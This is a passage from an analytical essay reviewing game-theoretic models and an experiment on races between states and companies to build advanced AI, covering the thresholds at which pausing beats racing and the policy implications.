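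If the danger were greater still, a country would do better to pause even if its rival raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces all of these games. Two states each choose to race for superintelligence or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that pauses has none. If neither state loses control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either loses control, both get −C.

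Two equally capable states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. A state improves its odds if it races while its rival pauses, and how much depends on how uncertain the technology is. At the lower level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The table shows what a state can expect when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

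| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| C = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the gap between losing control and defeat is as large as the gap between defeat and victory, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 2, they are in a stag hunt. When C is 10, each state should pause whatever the other does. Even a state certain to win the race would then have an expected payoff of −0.65 from racing, less than the 0 it would get from losing safely.

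The appendix to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives exact thresholds. If s is the safety of a state that races, σ is the technological uncertainty, B is (1 − s)/σ, and P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state should pause beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W × P × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ s × W × P × (exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

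For two equal states with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds when W is 1 are 1.59 if the rival pauses and 8.86 if it races. When W is 0.7, they fall to 0.81 and 5.91. A state that put the harm from losing control, C, at 7 should therefore race against a racing rival if the winner took everything (W = 1), but pause if the loser kept 30% of the value of winning (W = 0.7). When W is 0.3, a state should pause if its rival pauses, however small C is, and should pause against a racing rival if C is above 1.96.

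Roussel and colleagues call the situation below both thresholds Preemption, because fear of the rival makes both states race. They call the situation between the thresholds Trust, where either both pause or both race. They call the situation above both thresholds Safe Harmony, where both pause. A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. For example, if C is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, the frontrunner should pause even though its rival is racing. The rival should still race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

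Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk based on surveys in which many researchers gave at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes from advanced AI. But those researchers were estimating how dangerous AI is, not how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The thresholds are also sensitive to the assumed risk. If racing carried a 30% risk, two equal states with W = 1 should agree to pause when C is above 0.58, but one should pause alone only when C is above 21. The gap is this large because, in the model, a state that takes more risk also goes faster, so a rival willing to take a 30% risk is much harder to beat.

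Roussel and colleagues believe that they improve on Armstrong and colleagues by allowing a disaster to be much worse than defeat. But Armstrong's scale already allows this, because a very bad disaster makes the difference between winning and losing look small. Converting one scale to the other gives

enmity = W / (1 + C)

Suppose a government estimates how much worse a rival's safe victory would be than its own, as a share of how much worse a disaster would be. Against an equal rival, and with the 15% risk, it should start a race only if that share is more than 39%, and join a race that its rival won't leave if the share is more than 10%.

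Governments act on how much harm they think losing control of AI would cause, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimated harm is rising. They cite open letters, an American poll in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The order is weak evidence of a lasting change, since Trump revoked it in January 2025.

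### Races that go on for years

Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability above which AI becomes dangerous, rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they pause, the risk remains until safety research raises the threshold to that company's level.

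Each company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it would be to race at full speed from the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they can't keep to a safe pace together |
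| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either race or keep to a safe pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keep to a safe pace; racing forever is no longer stable |

Greater danger makes companies more careful here, and faster safety research makes them more willing to wait for it. In the middle range, both companies would earn more by keeping to a safe pace, but they may race because each expects the other to. This range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows when one company's progress hurts the other more.

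In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, whether a company slightly ahead should slow down depends on what its rival does after catching up. The hazard is 0.9, within the middle range of 0.5 to 1. The leader slows to a safe pace while its rival races. If the rival slows down once it catches up, both stay safe. If it never slows down, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

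Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to keep. If a company's rival can see only the models it has released, the company could race in secret and build a lead before the rival noticed. In the middle range, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. With a constant hazard and the same profit figures as in the example, the longest delay that still allows a safe pace is 86% shorter at a hazard of 0.6 than at 0.9. Companies therefore need to see each other's internal progress quite quickly when the danger is moderate.

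In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous because teams choose only once and can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Companies that compete repeatedly can also use it to catch a rival breaking an agreement, and the prospect of a renewed race gives the rival a reason to comply. Outside evaluators are more useful than a leaderboard for detecting violations, since a leaderboard shows only how close the competition is.

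Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their profits. If companies also cared about everyone else a disaster would hurt, they would find it easier to hold back. But the result also depends on both companies recognising the danger, because a company that thought the danger was low would see no reason to slow down.

### What one careful company can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of the prize. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering behind AI to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each considers only the damage to itself. The companies also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the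 period, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning it by 2.5.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
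| All follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for being early brings the companies most of the way to the safest outcome. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. The table therefore can't show how dangerous a real race would be. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The very slow rows also assume that companies keep doubling their computing power every six months. After 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would be more than all the computing power they started with.

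If only one company adopts the joint rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it. A company in Anthropic's position can make the race somewhat safer on its own, but most of the benefit depends on the others adopting the rule too.

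Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Suppose the audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. With 25% still going to safety and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

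A more surprising result is that companies would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group if they published every discovery immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up everyone's AI, so each would bear the full risk it created. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would learn whatever the companies published.

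### What people did in an experimental race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played technology companies racing in pairs. In each round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

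A player who always chose unsafe development and finished first or tied had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points, depending on the version of the game. The chance was half as high if they chose it half the time.

In the 90% version, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each over an average race of nine rounds. Against a safe rival, a player who was always unsafe could expect only about 12. But a player who was unsafe just once in nine rounds could expect about 99, because they had a 10% chance of losing everything and would otherwise win the prize. Taking a small risk therefore raised a player's expected score if the other player was careful, just as being slightly less safe is enough to overtake a rival in Armstrong's model.

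Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe.

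The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimates pointed the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

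The experiment is better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads than that fear of losing causes it. Every player faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show whether people would have behaved more safely with a smaller prize. The risks also fell only on the person who took them, whereas an AI disaster would harm careful companies too.

### The case for racing anyway

The best reason to race is that a rival won't stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 12% if one of two equal states pauses while the other races, and 15% if both race. Pausing alone removes little of the danger because the rival creates most of it. By racing, the state that would have paused adds less than three percentage points of risk and raises its own chance of finishing first from 18% to 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain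 to race, but they don't think it is reasonable to assume this.

A rival is rarely certain to race whatever its opponent does. Suppose the rival will certainly race if a state races, but might pause if the state pauses. With W = 1 and C = 1, where the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, the state does better to pause if its rival is more than 49% likely to follow. If C is 2, a one-in-three chance is enough. A government that wants to race therefore needs evidence that its rival is racing now and would continue even if the government paused. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could start a race that America might lose.

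Someone might instead want to race because the rival would be a terrible winner. If a rival's victory would certainly lead to a permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction, enmity is about 0.5, which is above the 39% threshold, so a state should race even against an equal rival that had paused. But if the chance of such a tyranny was only 20%, because the rival might fail to turn its lead into lasting control or might rule tolerably, enmity would fall to 0.1. Racing would then be a close call against a rival that was also racing, and a mistake against one that had paused. Enmity also depends on how the rival compares with the home government, so someone who fears that their own leaders would abuse such power should use a lower number.

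The remaining argument works even for someone who doesn't care who wins. A careful developer may need to stay ahead to have time to make its AI safe before a careless one catches up. Suppose a careless rival would run a 30% risk of disaster if it won unopposed. A careful developer that joined the race would have an even chance of winning, but hurrying would raise its risk to 15%. The overall risk would then be 22.5%, so joining would make everyone safer. But if the competition drove the careless rival to take a 50% risk, the overall risk would be 32.5%, and the careful developer should have stayed out. In this example, joining helps only if the rival's risk stays below 45%.

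A careful developer must also be willing to give up some of its lead to take precautions. In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer because it can take more precautions and still finish first. A developer that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up some of the safety it wanted the lead for, and it regains that safety only by slowing down later, while a rival is catching up.
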